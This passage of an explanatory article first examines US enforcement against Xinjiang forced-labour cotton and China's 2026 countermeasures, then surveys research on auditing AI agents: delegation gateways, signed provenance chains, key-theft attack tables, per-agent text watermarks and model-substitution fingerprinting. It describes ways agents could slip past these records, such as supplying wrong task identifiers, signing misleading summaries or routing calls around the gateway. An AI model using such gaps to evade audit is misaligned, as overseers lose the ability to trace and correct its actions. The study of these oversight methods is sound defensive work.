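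Customs may release a shipment because the importer showed that the law did not apply, for example because the cotton in a shirt grew in Texas, or because the importer accepted that the law applied and proved that nobody used forced labour. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the dashboard does not separate the two, so outsiders cannot tell how often evidence of origin freed a shipment.

None of these figures measures how much Xinjiang cotton gets past customs. If customs stops half as many shirts as the year before, importers may have changed their suppliers, or officers may have inspected fewer shirts.

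### Forty-three more companies on the Entity List

The UFLPA Entity List names companies whose goods customs presumes to be products of forced labour. On 31 July 2026 the US government announced that it was adding 43 companies, effective 3 August. This was the list's largest expansion so far and brought it to 187 companies, according to HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026).

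Thomson Reuters' *DHS updates UFLPA Entity List* (2026) reports that four of the companies were added for links to labour-transfer programmes and 41 for obtaining materials connected to Xinjiang or to government labour schemes. Two were added on both grounds. The additions include cotton and clothing companies, along with producers of aluminium, titanium, lithium, medicines and tomatoes.

The abstract of the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice Regarding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026) does not give the evidence for each listing. Officials may have used origin tests for some of the cotton companies, but a test alone could not justify listing a company, because it only points to a region. The cotton's origin would not be relevant for the four companies linked to labour transfers, since a factory in eastern China can employ Uyghur workers under a state scheme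 while spinning only Brazilian cotton.

Origin tests also cannot clear goods from a listed company. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's August summary (2026), the presumption of forced labour covers products containing anything a newly listed company made. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *43 Companies Added to UFLPA Entity List* (2026) reports that many of the 43 operate outside Xinjiang. If one of them spins yarn from Texas cotton, an isotope test may correctly identify the cotton's origin, but customs will still presume that a shirt made from the yarn is a product of forced labour.

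Tests matter more earlier in an investigation, when officers suspect a shipment or when an importer is gathering evidence. They also attract political attention. IANS reported that in October 2026, after the Labubu tests, eight US lawmakers asked the Department of Homeland Security what customs had stopped and how the department considers new companies for the list. They also asked about goods that factories in third countries process or assemble using Chinese components, and about the department's use of AI to assess evidence of origin.

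### Clean cotton for one market

Even if repeated tests did show a fall in Xinjiang cotton in American shops, companies might only have moved it into goods for other countries. Suppose a spinner uses 100 tonnes of cotton a year, 60 from Brazil and 40 from Xinjiang, and half of its yarn goes into shirts for the United States. At first it blends everything evenly. Then it reserves Brazilian cotton for the American orders:

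| | Xinjiang share in US shirts | Xinjiang share in other shirts | Xinjiang cotton bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40% | 40 tonnes |
| After | 0% | 80% | 40 tonnes |

Tests in American shops would show complete success, although the spinner buys as much from Xinjiang as before.

Production figures are compatible with this kind of redirection. Carlson and Weaver's estimates for the US International Trade Commission imply that Xinjiang harvested about 5.6 million tonnes of cotton in 2021, the year the region-wide import ban began. China's statistics bureau put the 2025 harvest at 6.165 million tonnes, about 10 per cent more. The ban has not stopped farmers in Xinjiang from growing cotton, but the larger harvest does not prove that companies diverted it from American orders to European ones. Chinese consumers may have bought more of it, or Chinese mills may have used it in place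 of imported cotton.

Trade routes changed too, but the cotton that Murphy's team traced through factories elsewhere in Asia still reaches the United States, by a longer route.

Statements from two companies give more direct evidence that some companies treat markets differently. The Chinese textile company Jiangsu Lianfa told Murphy's team that the cotton for its export business came mainly from abroad. Pop Mart promised to replace cotton with other materials in products for the American market. Neither statement shows where the company's remaining Xinjiang cotton goes, if it uses any.

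A better test would be to buy the same T-shirt in Chicago, Berlin and Shanghai in the same month and send all three to one laboratory. If the Chicago shirts consistently passed and the others consistently failed, the brand would almost certainly be running separate supply lines. The 2022 tests for German television can't show whether brands do this, because the reporters had no American versions of the same clothes to compare.

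Companies that defend their sourcing can reply that separate supply lines are still progress, since a mill must know where each bale came from to keep Xinjiang cotton out of American orders. The spinner in the example has to store the two cottons separately, clean its machines between runs and record which yarn went to which customer. Once it can do this for one customer, it can do it for others at little extra cost, and "we cannot know" stops being a good excuse in Europe. But this knowledge does not reduce how much Xinjiang cotton the mill buys unless other customers ask for the same treatment.

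If Pop Mart dressed its American dolls in polyester, as it plans to, it would no longer have to find out where any cotton grew. But the UFLPA covers all goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, so the company would still have to establish where the polyester and its ingredients came from.

### China's Order No. 2

On 5 August 2026, two days after the 43 listings took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce issued its Order No. 2 of the year. The text, published as *关于对应用DNA科学公司等6家美国实体采取反制措施的决定* (2026) ("Decision on taking countermeasures against six US entities including Applied DNA Sciences"), forbids organisations and individuals in China to do business or cooperate with six American organisations:

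- Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, the partners in the survey of 822 products
- Altana Technologies, which maps supply chains for US customs
- the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), an industry coalition whose code of conduct and factory audits are widely used in electronics
- Verite Group
- Human Rights in China, a campaign group in New York

Steptoe and Pinsent Masons both identify Verite Group as Verité, an organisation that investigates labour conditions. However, the order lists an address for Verite Group in Sterling, Virginia, and Verité is based in Massachusetts, so the ministry may have meant a different company.

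The ministry said that the United States had recently sanctioned Chinese companies under the pretext of "forced labor", in serious violation of international law and of China's sovereignty, security and development interests. It said the six entities had "assisted and supported" these sanctions, in the English wording of Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* observes that the order does not identify what the RBA did that amounted to assistance. The order also contains no claim that Applied DNA or Stratum Reservoir got a test result wrong.

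Accounts differ on whether the order was a response to the 43 listings. Morrison Foerster writes that the ministry stated no connection. But Wu and Leung (2026), in *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’*, report that the ministry said its measures that day responded to the listings and to American restrictions on Chinese drones. The order itself mentions only recent sanctions over forced labour, so the explicit link seems to come from the ministry's accompanying statements.

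The order's ban on cooperation is broad, and Morrison Foerster thinks it plausibly covers training, membership and the supply of data, even without payment. The order does not freeze assets or bar anyone from entering China. According to Pinsent Masons, it binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies but does not directly bind their overseas headquarters. A company that ignores it may lose the right to import, export or send data abroad. Pinsent Masons also stresses that China has not banned supply-chain checks or outside audits as such.

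Chinese law also makes it riskier for a brand to act on a failed origin test. Steptoe warns that companies may face legal claims in China if they drop a supplier and attribute the decision to foreign sanctions or human-rights rules. It advises them to base such decisions on neutral commercial criteria. A brand that follows this advice after a failed test has good reason not to mention the test, so outsiders will find it harder to learn whether the result changed anything.

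### Checks that work from outside China

Steptoe divides the organisations on the list by whether they need cooperation from people in China. The RBA and Verité do, because factories have to let their auditors in. On 6 August, a Chinese trade body for metals and minerals told its members to stop RBA audits, training, payments and data submissions immediately. Altana builds its map by observation, so it doesn't need anyone in China to agree. China can make the map less complete by stopping its own companies from adding data, but it can't prevent Altana from reading records from other countries, such as a bill of lading from Sri Lanka.

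By the same reasoning, a test on a shirt bought in Ohio belongs mostly with Altana's map. The buyer needs a shop and a laboratory, and the Chinese mill need never know. But an origin test also needs reference cotton of known origin, and for Xinjiang somebody has to bring that out of China:

| Check | What it needs from people in China | Probable effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| RBA factory audit | Access to the site, workers and records | Stops |
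| Altana's map | Little, though suppliers can add data | Continues with less detail |
| Isotope test by Stratum Reservoir | Fresh reference cotton from Xinjiang | Continues, but the reference cotton may become outdated |

Reference cotton was already hard to get, since China exports almost none of its cotton as raw fibre. The reporters for German television relied on a sample hidden in a carpet. A person in China who now sends a sample to Stratum Reservoir would probably breach the order. Oritain and its European laboratories are not on the list, so they could still request samples, but they might struggle to find a willing sender. A decree of April 2026 ties the collection of supply-chain information in China to laws on data security and counter-espionage.

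Steptoe expects China to restrict data as well as add names to the list. It also thinks the reasoning behind the order could extend to other auditors, certification schemes and traceability companies active in China. If China limited exports of customs and logistics records, all foreign maps would lose information at once, including those of companies the ministry had never listed. A ban on sending cotton samples abroad would affect laboratories similarly.

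### Applied DNA becomes a cryptocurrency company

Applied DNA had left the cotton business by the time China acted against it. The renamed company, BNB Plus, describes itself as a "digital asset treasury" in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for the year to September 2025. Its main strategy is to buy and hold BNB, the Binance blockchain's cryptocurrency, and earn a return on it. A subsidiary still makes DNA and RNA for the drug industry. The filing lists the same address, 50 Health Sciences Drive in Stony Brook, New York, that the Chinese order gives for Applied DNA Sciences.

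The filing confirms that Applied DNA announced its exit from DNA tagging and security services on 13 February 2025 and cut about a fifth of its staff. The same division did isotope testing of textiles. The company notified customers that it would stop accepting samples after 19 March 2025, more than 16 months before the order. The Global Times, though hostile to the company, also reported the change, citing a May 2026 filing in which BNB Plus said it no longer tested textiles.

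The accounts suggest that the company left because of its losses. It had an operating loss of about $16 million for the year, including a $2.7 million write-down of drug-industry technology, on revenue of about $2.1 million. Revenue from tagging cotton grew by about $226,000, which offset little of the loss. Service revenue in the tagging and security division fell by $129,000, which BNB Plus attributes to less isotope testing of textiles. The year before, when the company and Stratum Reservoir published their widely reported survey, its entire service revenue was only $1.04 million, so isotope testing cannot have brought in more than that.

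The new strategy has also had difficulties. Nasdaq was due to suspend trading in the company's shares on 14 July 2026, three weeks before the order, because their price had stayed below the exchange's one-dollar minimum, according to edgar.tools (2026).

The order therefore had little left to disrupt at Applied DNA. The work had also moved elsewhere. The notice to customers recommended two alternatives, Isotech (the Stratum Reservoir laboratory) and GenuTrace (a company founded by MeiLin Wan, who had run Applied DNA's textile sales). Isotech's parent company is on China's list, but GenuTrace is not.

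### Few testers, and the customers who pay them

The two cotton-testing companies on the list had worked as partners, so a brand that went to both would not have received two independent opinions. Losing Applied DNA also reduced laboratory capacity less than it might appear, because Isotech could still measure the cotton.

Most of the published findings about Xinjiang cotton come from a handful of organisations:

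| Organisation | Known customers or funders | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oritain | US customs, Shein, an American cotton programme | Has announced the phased purchase of three rival laboratories |
| Agroisolab | NDR reporters, Bloomberg News | One of those three laboratories |
| Stratum Reservoir | Clothing companies, Applied DNA | On China's list |
| Applied DNA | Clothing companies, a pilot funded by the US Labor Department | No longer tests cotton, on China's list |
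| Altana | US customs, importers | On China's list |

Steptoe notes that China's order covered both audits and supply-chain mapping, although the two work quite differently. A brand that used each as a backup for the other could lose access to both through its Chinese subsidiary on the same day. Steptoe recommends adding audit schemes based outside the United States and moving some verification out of China. For cotton, that could mean testing fabric after it reaches the sewing factory in Bangladesh, at a laboratory that does not depend on Stratum Reservoir or Oritain for reference samples.

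The Global Times calls Applied DNA, Stratum Reservoir and Altana "hired guns" and points to their government money. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, a party to the dispute, but some of its evidence comes from public documents. Altana's head of government affairs used to be an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, and a former head of customs sits on its advisory board. Altana has marketed its software to importers as a way to see their shipments through the "exact lens" that regulators use.

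These ties give Altana an interest in continued enforcement, but they do not show that the links it identifies between companies are wrong. Customers also differ in the results they want. A campaign group that pays for a test may hope for a positive result, while a clothing brand usually wants a negative one. Oritain has worked for both US customs and Shein. Chinese laboratories would face similar suspicion because staff of state agencies have taken part in the country's research on cotton origin.

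Blind samples would help with any of these customers. A brand or customs agency could mix cotton of known origin with its suspect samples without telling the laboratory which was which. A laboratory inclined to please its client would then not know what answer to give. The client would also learn how often the laboratory makes mistakes, and this would require only a few extra tests.

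## Signed records of which AI agent did the work

Origin tests try to recover a history that nobody in the supply chain recorded reliably. An AI platform can record work as it happens, because its agents hand over tasks and use tools by sending messages that software can log. Many companies already keep such logs, but even a log that lists every action correctly may not show which task each action belonged to.

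### Two calls and two tasks

Suppose agent A asks agent B to settle one customer's refund and add another customer to a mailing list. B makes one database call for each task, and the log shows that it read record 4471 at 10:02 and record 8820 at 10:03. If the customer in record 4471 later complains about unwanted advertising, an investigator needs to know whether B read that record for the mailing list. The investigator can't tell from the log, because the entries would be the same whether B read 4471 for the refund and 8820 for the mailing list or the other way round.

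Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that this problem is general. They call each grant of authority to an agent a delegation. If a log has at least two entries and none of them identifies its delegation, there are always at least two ways to divide the entries between two delegations. With n calls and two tasks that each account for at least one of them, the number of possible assignments is

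2ⁿ − 2

which is two for two calls and 1,022 for ten. The proof is simple, since nobody can read from a log what it never contained. The paper's six-entry illustration doesn't actually work, because the two groupings it contrasts put the same three entries together, but the general proof does not depend on it.

Investigators can still guess from the times if B finished one task before starting the other, but agents often work on several tasks at once and retry steps that fail. Tracing, a common monitoring technique, gives the same number to calls that triggered one another, but one task can start several unconnected traces, and one trace can contain work for several tasks. In another of the paper's examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, each in a separate trace. Grouping these five actions by time suggests one task, grouping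 by tool suggests two, and grouping by trace suggests five.

A spinner's books can have the same gap. They may show that the mill opened two lots of bales and sold two lots of yarn on the same day, but not which bales went into which yarn.

### A gateway that labels each call

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. For each delegation, the gateway issues an identifier tied to the user who authorised the work. It attaches this identifier to every call, along with the agent's name, the tool and the type of action, such as reading or sharing. If agent A passes part of its task to agent B, the new delegation also carries the original delegation's identifier, so an investigator can retrieve everything both agents did under the original task. The gateway marks any call without an identifier as unknown.

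In the example, record 4471 would now appear under either the refund or the mailing list. But the gateway has to identify which task B is working on. If B handles both in one session, the gateway may have to rely on the task identifier B supplies, and B could supply the wrong one. Someone checking the gateway's records could spot an identifier that appeared under two users, but not a swap between two tasks from the same user.

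The researchers simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents doing three kinds of work. They compared the gateway with three ways of reconstructing tasks from ordinary logs. Each cell gives the median number of groupings that fit the log, followed by the median share of a task's actions that the method found:

| Method | Parallel reading | Agents creating agents | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
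| Tracing | 1 / 6% | 1 / 100% | 1 / 4% |
| Time windows | 169 / 100% | 10,856 / 100% | 130 / 100% |
| Traces and time windows combined | 1,543 / 100% | 107,718 / 100% | 1,107 / 100% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, although its text attributes the 10,856 to tracing. Tracing looks unambiguous, but in two of the three cases it misses nearly all of a task's actions, because a typical task was scattered over 35 or 55 unconnected groups of calls. Time windows usually find all of them but leave many possible groupings.

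The gateway achieved a single grouping and found every action. This result was almost guaranteed, because the simulation scored the gateway against its own records. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how badly guessing works than of how well the gateway would work in practice. The perfect score also covers only calls that passed through the gateway, which the simulation set at 80 per cent of all calls.

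Signed records add little storage or delay. In a small trial with real tool calls, the average log entry grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the added delay was under 0.3 milliseconds for 95 per cent of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect both figures to rise in large deployments.

### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

The company that runs a gateway could edit its log afterwards. A digital signature lets outsiders detect such edits. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature from a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature still matches the document. An attestation is a signed statement about who produced or authorised something.

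A signature, like a supplier's declaration, shows who vouches for a statement but not whether it is true. But a signature is much harder to forge than a paper certificate. The forgers of India's organic-cotton certificates could not have produced a valid signature without the export authority's private key, though they could have used their cloned website to give buyers a false public key.

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which Dalugoda (2026) describes in *HDP*, attaches a signed record to a task and extends it at each hand-over. Suppose Alice asks an orchestrator to review a contract, and the orchestrator passes the reading to a legal subagent:

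1. Alice's system, called the issuer, creates a token with her identity, her request in plain language, and limits on the data and tools the agents may use. It signs this content to produce the root signature.
2. When the orchestrator takes on the task, the token gains a numbered entry called a hop. The hop gives the agent's name, the time and a short summary of what the agent is doing. Its signature also covers the root signature.
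3. When the subagent takes over, the token gains another hop, whose signature covers the root signature and the orchestrator's hop as well.
4. An auditor checks the numbering and all the signatures with the issuer's public key.

For hop n, the signature is

signatureₙ = Sign(root signature, hop 1, …, hop n − 1, new hop n)

If someone changes the orchestrator's hop, its signature and every later one fail. But if someone removes the last hop, the shorter chain still passes, because no later signature covers the missing hop. A newer version, Dalugoda's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), therefore treats completeness and protection against tampering as separate properties.

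A token with ten hops is about 4 to 8 kilobytes, and checking it takes less than two milliseconds without a network connection. An auditor can also compare Alice's request with each agent's summary to see where the task changed. But an agent can sign a misleading summary of its own work, and the signatures then preserve the error, much as a blockchain preserves a false first entry.

A more basic weakness is that the issuer's key signs every hop in the protocol's current version. So a valid hop proves that the issuer recorded the legal subagent as taking the job, but not that the subagent took it. This is close to a brand's supplier list, in which one company names the others. Dalugoda plans to give each agent its own key in a later version.

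The protocol's security analysis excludes key theft and leaves the issuer responsible for keeping the key safe. Someone who stole the key could forge the whole chain, beginning with Alice's request.

### Signing the output and the hand-over

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) considers agents run by different companies, which it calls deployers. After an incident, an investigator may want to know which deployer released a particular output and whether another deployer had asked it to do the work.

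The deployer's software signs a record of each output. When an agent finishes a memo, the software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It then signs a record containing the hash, the deployer's name, the time, a one-time number and a reference to the agent that delegated the task. The recipient recalculates the hash from the memo it received. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the deployer released exactly that text.

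The agent never holds the signing key, so a manipulated agent can't sign a record in the deployer's name. But the deployer's software will sign a memo whether or not the memo is any good. The signature also wouldn't prove that the deployer had used the model it promised, since the deployer could put the wrong name in the record.

Liu and Yu compare three ways of proving the hand-overs. The parent is the deployer that delegates a task and the child is the one that receives it. The times are averages for checking the hand-overs in a chain five levels deep:

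| Design | How a record refers to earlier work | Who signs a hand-over between companies | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | Hash of the parent's record | Child | 0.02 ms |
| Merkle chain | One combined hash of all earlier records | Child | 0.07 ms |
| Co-signed graph | Hash of the parent's record, in a statement with the child's full record | Parent and child | 0.50 ms |

As long as the keys stay secret, all three reveal whether somebody has altered, removed or transplanted an earlier record. The Merkle chain can also prove that a record belongs to it without revealing the others, although Liu and Yu did not test this. Only the co-signed graph proves that the parent agreed to the hand-over.

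With the linked list or the Merkle chain, only the child agent states who gave it the work, like a sewing factory that tells an inspector it supplies a famous brand. With the co-signed graph, parent and child both sign, which is closer to a cotton sale that both buyer and seller confirm.

The extra signature adds little delay. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks under each condition, using a language model on a laptop. The average task took 771 milliseconds without evidence, 826 with the linked list and 813 with the co-signed graph. The linked list's slower time was probably due to chance, since it requires less work than the graph. The co-signed evidence took about two kilobytes of storage per task. In a separate test on three cloud servers, creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0, but the test left out encrypted connections and other things a real service would need.

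The larger drawback is that the delegation fails if the parent refuses to sign or does not answer in time, for example because it is offline. The signed statement includes the hash of the child's output, so the parent can sign only after the child has done the work. A parent could therefore disown the job by refusing to sign, leaving the child with no co-signed proof that anybody had asked for it. A cotton buyer could similarly refuse to confirm a delivery that had become embarrassing.

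### If somebody steals a key

The designs differ most when a thief has the child's key. Anyone who can see a parent's record can calculate its hash, so with the linked list or the Merkle chain, the thief can create a record claiming that an uninvolved company delegated the work, and an auditor will accept it. A dishonest child could do the same with its own key. The co-signed graph blocks this because the company named as the parent never signed.

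| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list and Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Name an uninvolved company as the parent | Succeeds | Fails |
| Parent's | Rewrite the parent's record after the child has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| One deployer's | Rewrite the later part of a chain that stayed within that deployer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Parent's and child's | Invent a hand-over between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

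The last row also describes what happens if the two companies collude. Two signatures then offer no more protection than a buyer's confirmation of a fictitious cotton delivery.

Liu and Yu recommend the linked list for work within one company and co-signing for work across companies. In a separate test, their software rejected all 27,000 faulty chains. They rightly treat this as a check of their code, because they chose the kinds of tampering themselves.

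### Attribution completeness and chain depth

A log can have valid signatures and still omit some of the agents involved. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, requires every log entry to identify the whole chain of original requester, planning agent, executing agent and tool. Recording the planner separately matters because an orchestrator may choose an action that a subagent performs.

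Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, offer two measures of how much of this chain a record preserves. They start from the agent that carried out an action and work back to the person who set the task. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the entire chain:

attribution completeness = actions with a complete chain / all relevant actions

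Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap:

chain depth = total links recovered / all relevant actions

Suppose a legal subagent takes ten actions for an orchestrator working for Alice. The true chain for each action has three links: subagent, orchestrator and Alice. The record contains the full chain for six actions and only the subagent for three, and it omits the tenth action entirely. Attribution completeness is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Chain depth is

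(6 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 2.1

out of a possible 3.

Another system might record the subagent and the orchestrator for all ten actions but never Alice. Its chain depth would be 2.0, almost the same as the first system's, but its attribution completeness would be zero. Its records would be better for finding a faulty subagent, while the first system's would be better for finding out who authorised an action. An entry that named the subagent and Alice but not the orchestrator would count as only one link, because the count stops at the gap.

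Both measures require knowing the number of relevant actions. An auditor unaware of the missing tenth action would calculate a completeness of 6/9, or 67 per cent, so leaving an action out of the log would raise the score. Supplier lists have the same problem. Outsiders could tell how incomplete Mizuno's list was only because the company also disclosed its total number of first-tier suppliers.

Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a working tool that some of them built. It checks agents' actions before they happen and signs a linked record of each one, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis reaches the highest of the paper's four levels of protection against tampering, but it reliably records only the agent that carried out the action, not the full chain behind it.

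### Drafts and prototypes

Few working systems keep signed records of this kind. The 2025 AI Agent Index, cited in Dalugoda's *HDP*, surveyed 30 deployed agent systems and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. More may do so now. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace every consequential action to a human, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

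Experiments are more encouraging. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested signed records, and an automated auditor traced 98 per cent of deliberate misconduct to the right agent.

Standards are at an early stage. Dalugoda's October 2026 version of the protocol is a draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft has no official status and expires in April 2027. It forbids services from using a token to grant or refuse access, so the token is now only a record for auditors to read later. This avoids creating a second security system that could fail or conflict with the main one, but it also lets an agent keep working without a token.

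Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a broader framework in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. Their IETF draft, dated May, was due to expire on 19 November unless they renewed it. The user's system, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction, and a shared identifier links the records. An auditor can then compare the agent's account with the service's, much as Murphy's team checked Ocean Lanka's statement against shipping records. The draft recommends a separate auditing service because an agent's own record of its actions may be useful but cannot settle a dispute with an outsider.

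### Work that leaves the platform

A platform that runs every agent itself can record the work directly, because it starts each subagent, carries its messages and has access to every tool call that passes through its systems. In the contract example, its record could show whether the orchestrator called the legal subagent at all and which model produced the answer. Clothing brands rely on declarations from their suppliers. To know as much about a T-shirt, a brand would have to run the gins, mills and sewing factory itself and watch workers open each bale.

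This advantage applies only to work done within the platform. Suppose the legal subagent sends a clause to another company's translation agent. The platform can record the request and the reply, but not whether the outside agent translated the clause itself or passed it to someone else. Whoever did the translation may go unrecorded, like a workshop that a sewing factory hires without telling the brand. If the subagent contacts the translation agent without going through the gateway, the platform may not even record that the clause was sent.

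Mishra and Sharad suggest two partial safeguards. A company can block every route except the one through the gateway, or it can check whether a tool that agents would normally have used left no entries. Neither shows what happens inside another company. The outside service's records could show this, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their framework does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened.

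A platform could refuse to send work to agents whose operators will not co-sign, much as American universities require the companies that make their branded goods to disclose which factories they use. The translation company would then have to sign the result, but it could still sign for work it had secretly given to another agent.

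## Identifying an AI agent from its output, and how many spot checks are needed

Signed records can also get lost, for example when somebody copies an agent's answer into an email without the logs. The auditor then has only the text, much as someone testing a shirt from a shop has only the fibre.

### A hidden signal in the choice of words

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose giving each agent a faint statistical signal that an auditor can later find in its writing. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token it knows and picks one partly at random, favouring high scores. The method adjusts those scores slightly:

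1. The agent's secret key sets a pattern of small increases and decreases.
2. Software shuffles the vocabulary before applying the pattern. The shuffle depends on the key and the preceding text, so the same word may gain in one sentence and lose in the next.
3. The model picks its next token from the adjusted scores.
4. An auditor who holds all the keys repeats the shuffle and looks up how much each agent's key would have raised or lowered each token in the text.

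The auditor then averages these adjustments over a window of 64 tokens:

score for an agent = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₄) / 64

Here x is the adjustment that the agent's key gives to each token. The agent that wrote the passage picks more raised tokens than lowered ones, so its score is positive, while the other agents' scores stay near zero. A single token provides almost no evidence, but averaging 64 independent tokens cuts the random variation to an eighth. The software slides the window along the text and looks for places where the highest-scoring agent changes. Much wider windows work badly because they often include text from more than one agent.

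The main experiment used teams of four, five or six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. All the agents ran the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent:

| Method | Uses a key | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed tracing | Yes | 82–87% |
| Two earlier watermarks, with one key per agent | Yes | 74–84% |
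| Comparing passages with a prototype for each agent | No | 73–77% |
| Asking an AI judge to separate the speakers | No | 19–32% |

Measured by passage, the text that keyed tracing assigned to an agent overlapped with the text that agent had written by an average of 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The earlier watermarks reached 0.61 to 0.73.

The signal did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on two sets of maths problems. Each set had only 100 problems, so a loss of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

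Editing weakens the signal, and heavier rewriting gradually erases it. Cutting the text short or translating it into French and back did little harm, while translating it into Chinese and back or replacing some passages with unmarked text did more. The auditor in these tests already knew where each passage began and ended, so the losses in practice would probably be larger.

The method also needs every agent's operator to cooperate, and the study does not deal with forgery. An undeclared agent would have no key on the auditor's list. Because the software attributes each passage to the listed agent with the highest score, it would credit the undeclared agent's work to a listed agent unless the auditor also set a minimum score. A subagent could also rewrite another agent's answer, and the text would then carry the subagent's signal even though the other agent had done the work.

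### Checking which model a provider ran

A company can charge for an expensive AI model and answer with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to detect this when the customer sees only the answers. It also discusses secure hardware that could prove which model ran, but providers would have to adopt it.

A tester can look for a fingerprint without the provider's help. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a signature that comes from a model's own characteristics, such as its patterns of behaviour. A watermark, by contrast, is something people add on purpose.

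In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three unofficial resellers, each offering eight models. Their fingerprinting tool sends each model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 offerings (46 per cent) matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

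On services the researchers set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At the 3 per cent rate, 24 honest offerings would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is very unlikely to explain the eleven that were flagged. But four of the eleven matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and saving money is an unlikely motive for such a substitution. The tool may have confused closely related models in some of these cases. The researchers' own services included only three kinds of substitution, so the 3 per cent rate may not hold for every pair of models.

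The newest large test, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the reseller's score with the official one. Scores differed enough for the researchers to flag seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two groups would arise about 7 per cent of the time.

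A flag does not show which model answered, because a reseller could also have changed the instructions or settings. A reseller that isn't flagged may still be dishonest. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's official answers with another model's, the test always caught Claude Haiku 4.5 but caught GPT-6 Luna, a model from Astra's own family, only 4 per cent of the time.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. Resellers may have changed what they served, but the researchers did not measure how often the official service would gain or lose a flag when compared with itself.

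*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for partial substitution. It requires a copy of the advertised model, so it works only for models whose developers have released them. The tester runs this copy and calculates how surprising it would find each answer:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's settings, such as how much randomness it allows, can make all its answers look a little unusual. The test therefore adjusts for any shift in the whole batch, then counts the answers with z above 3. It wrongly flagged each honest provider at most 6.9 per cent of the time.

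When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 cases. The test never detected the previous version of the same model when its developer served it with ordinary user settings. When another company served that older version, the test detected it 69 per cent of the time. A provider's settings can therefore affect detection as much as the model itself does.

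A fingerprint can also perform better in development than on new cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a way to recognise model families from the number of tokens a service counted in each request. The method got a perfect result during development, but it could give a result for only half of the new pairs of services, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

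### Comparison with fibre tests

A keyed signal in text is like a DNA tag on cotton. Somebody has to add it beforehand, and finding it links the text to a key, as a tag links fibre to a gin. If the signal is missing, the text may come from another agent, or an editor may have rewritten it.

A model's natural style is more like an isotope ratio. Nobody has to add it, so a tester can look for it without the supplier's cooperation. But the tester needs reference samples that cover normal variation, because a provider's settings can shift a model's style as a hot summer shifts the isotopes in cotton. *API-TAIL* deals with this by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 configurations to define what counts as unusual.

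Two subagents running the same model may share a style, just as two farms in the same climate can produce cotton with the same isotope ratios. This may be why the AI judges in the keyed-tracing experiment did so badly. With four agents, they assigned 28 to 32 per cent of tokens correctly, when random guessing would get 25 per cent if the agents wrote equal amounts. Comparing passages with prototypes, also without a key, worked much better than the judges did, perhaps because agents with different jobs write about different subjects. Differences in subject would help to separate a legal subagent from a translator, but not two legal subagents with the same instructions.

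Partial substitution is in one way easier to detect than a cotton blend. A laboratory can measure only the average of a blend, but when a reseller switches models between requests, each answer still comes from a single model, so a tester can look for the few answers that stand out.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

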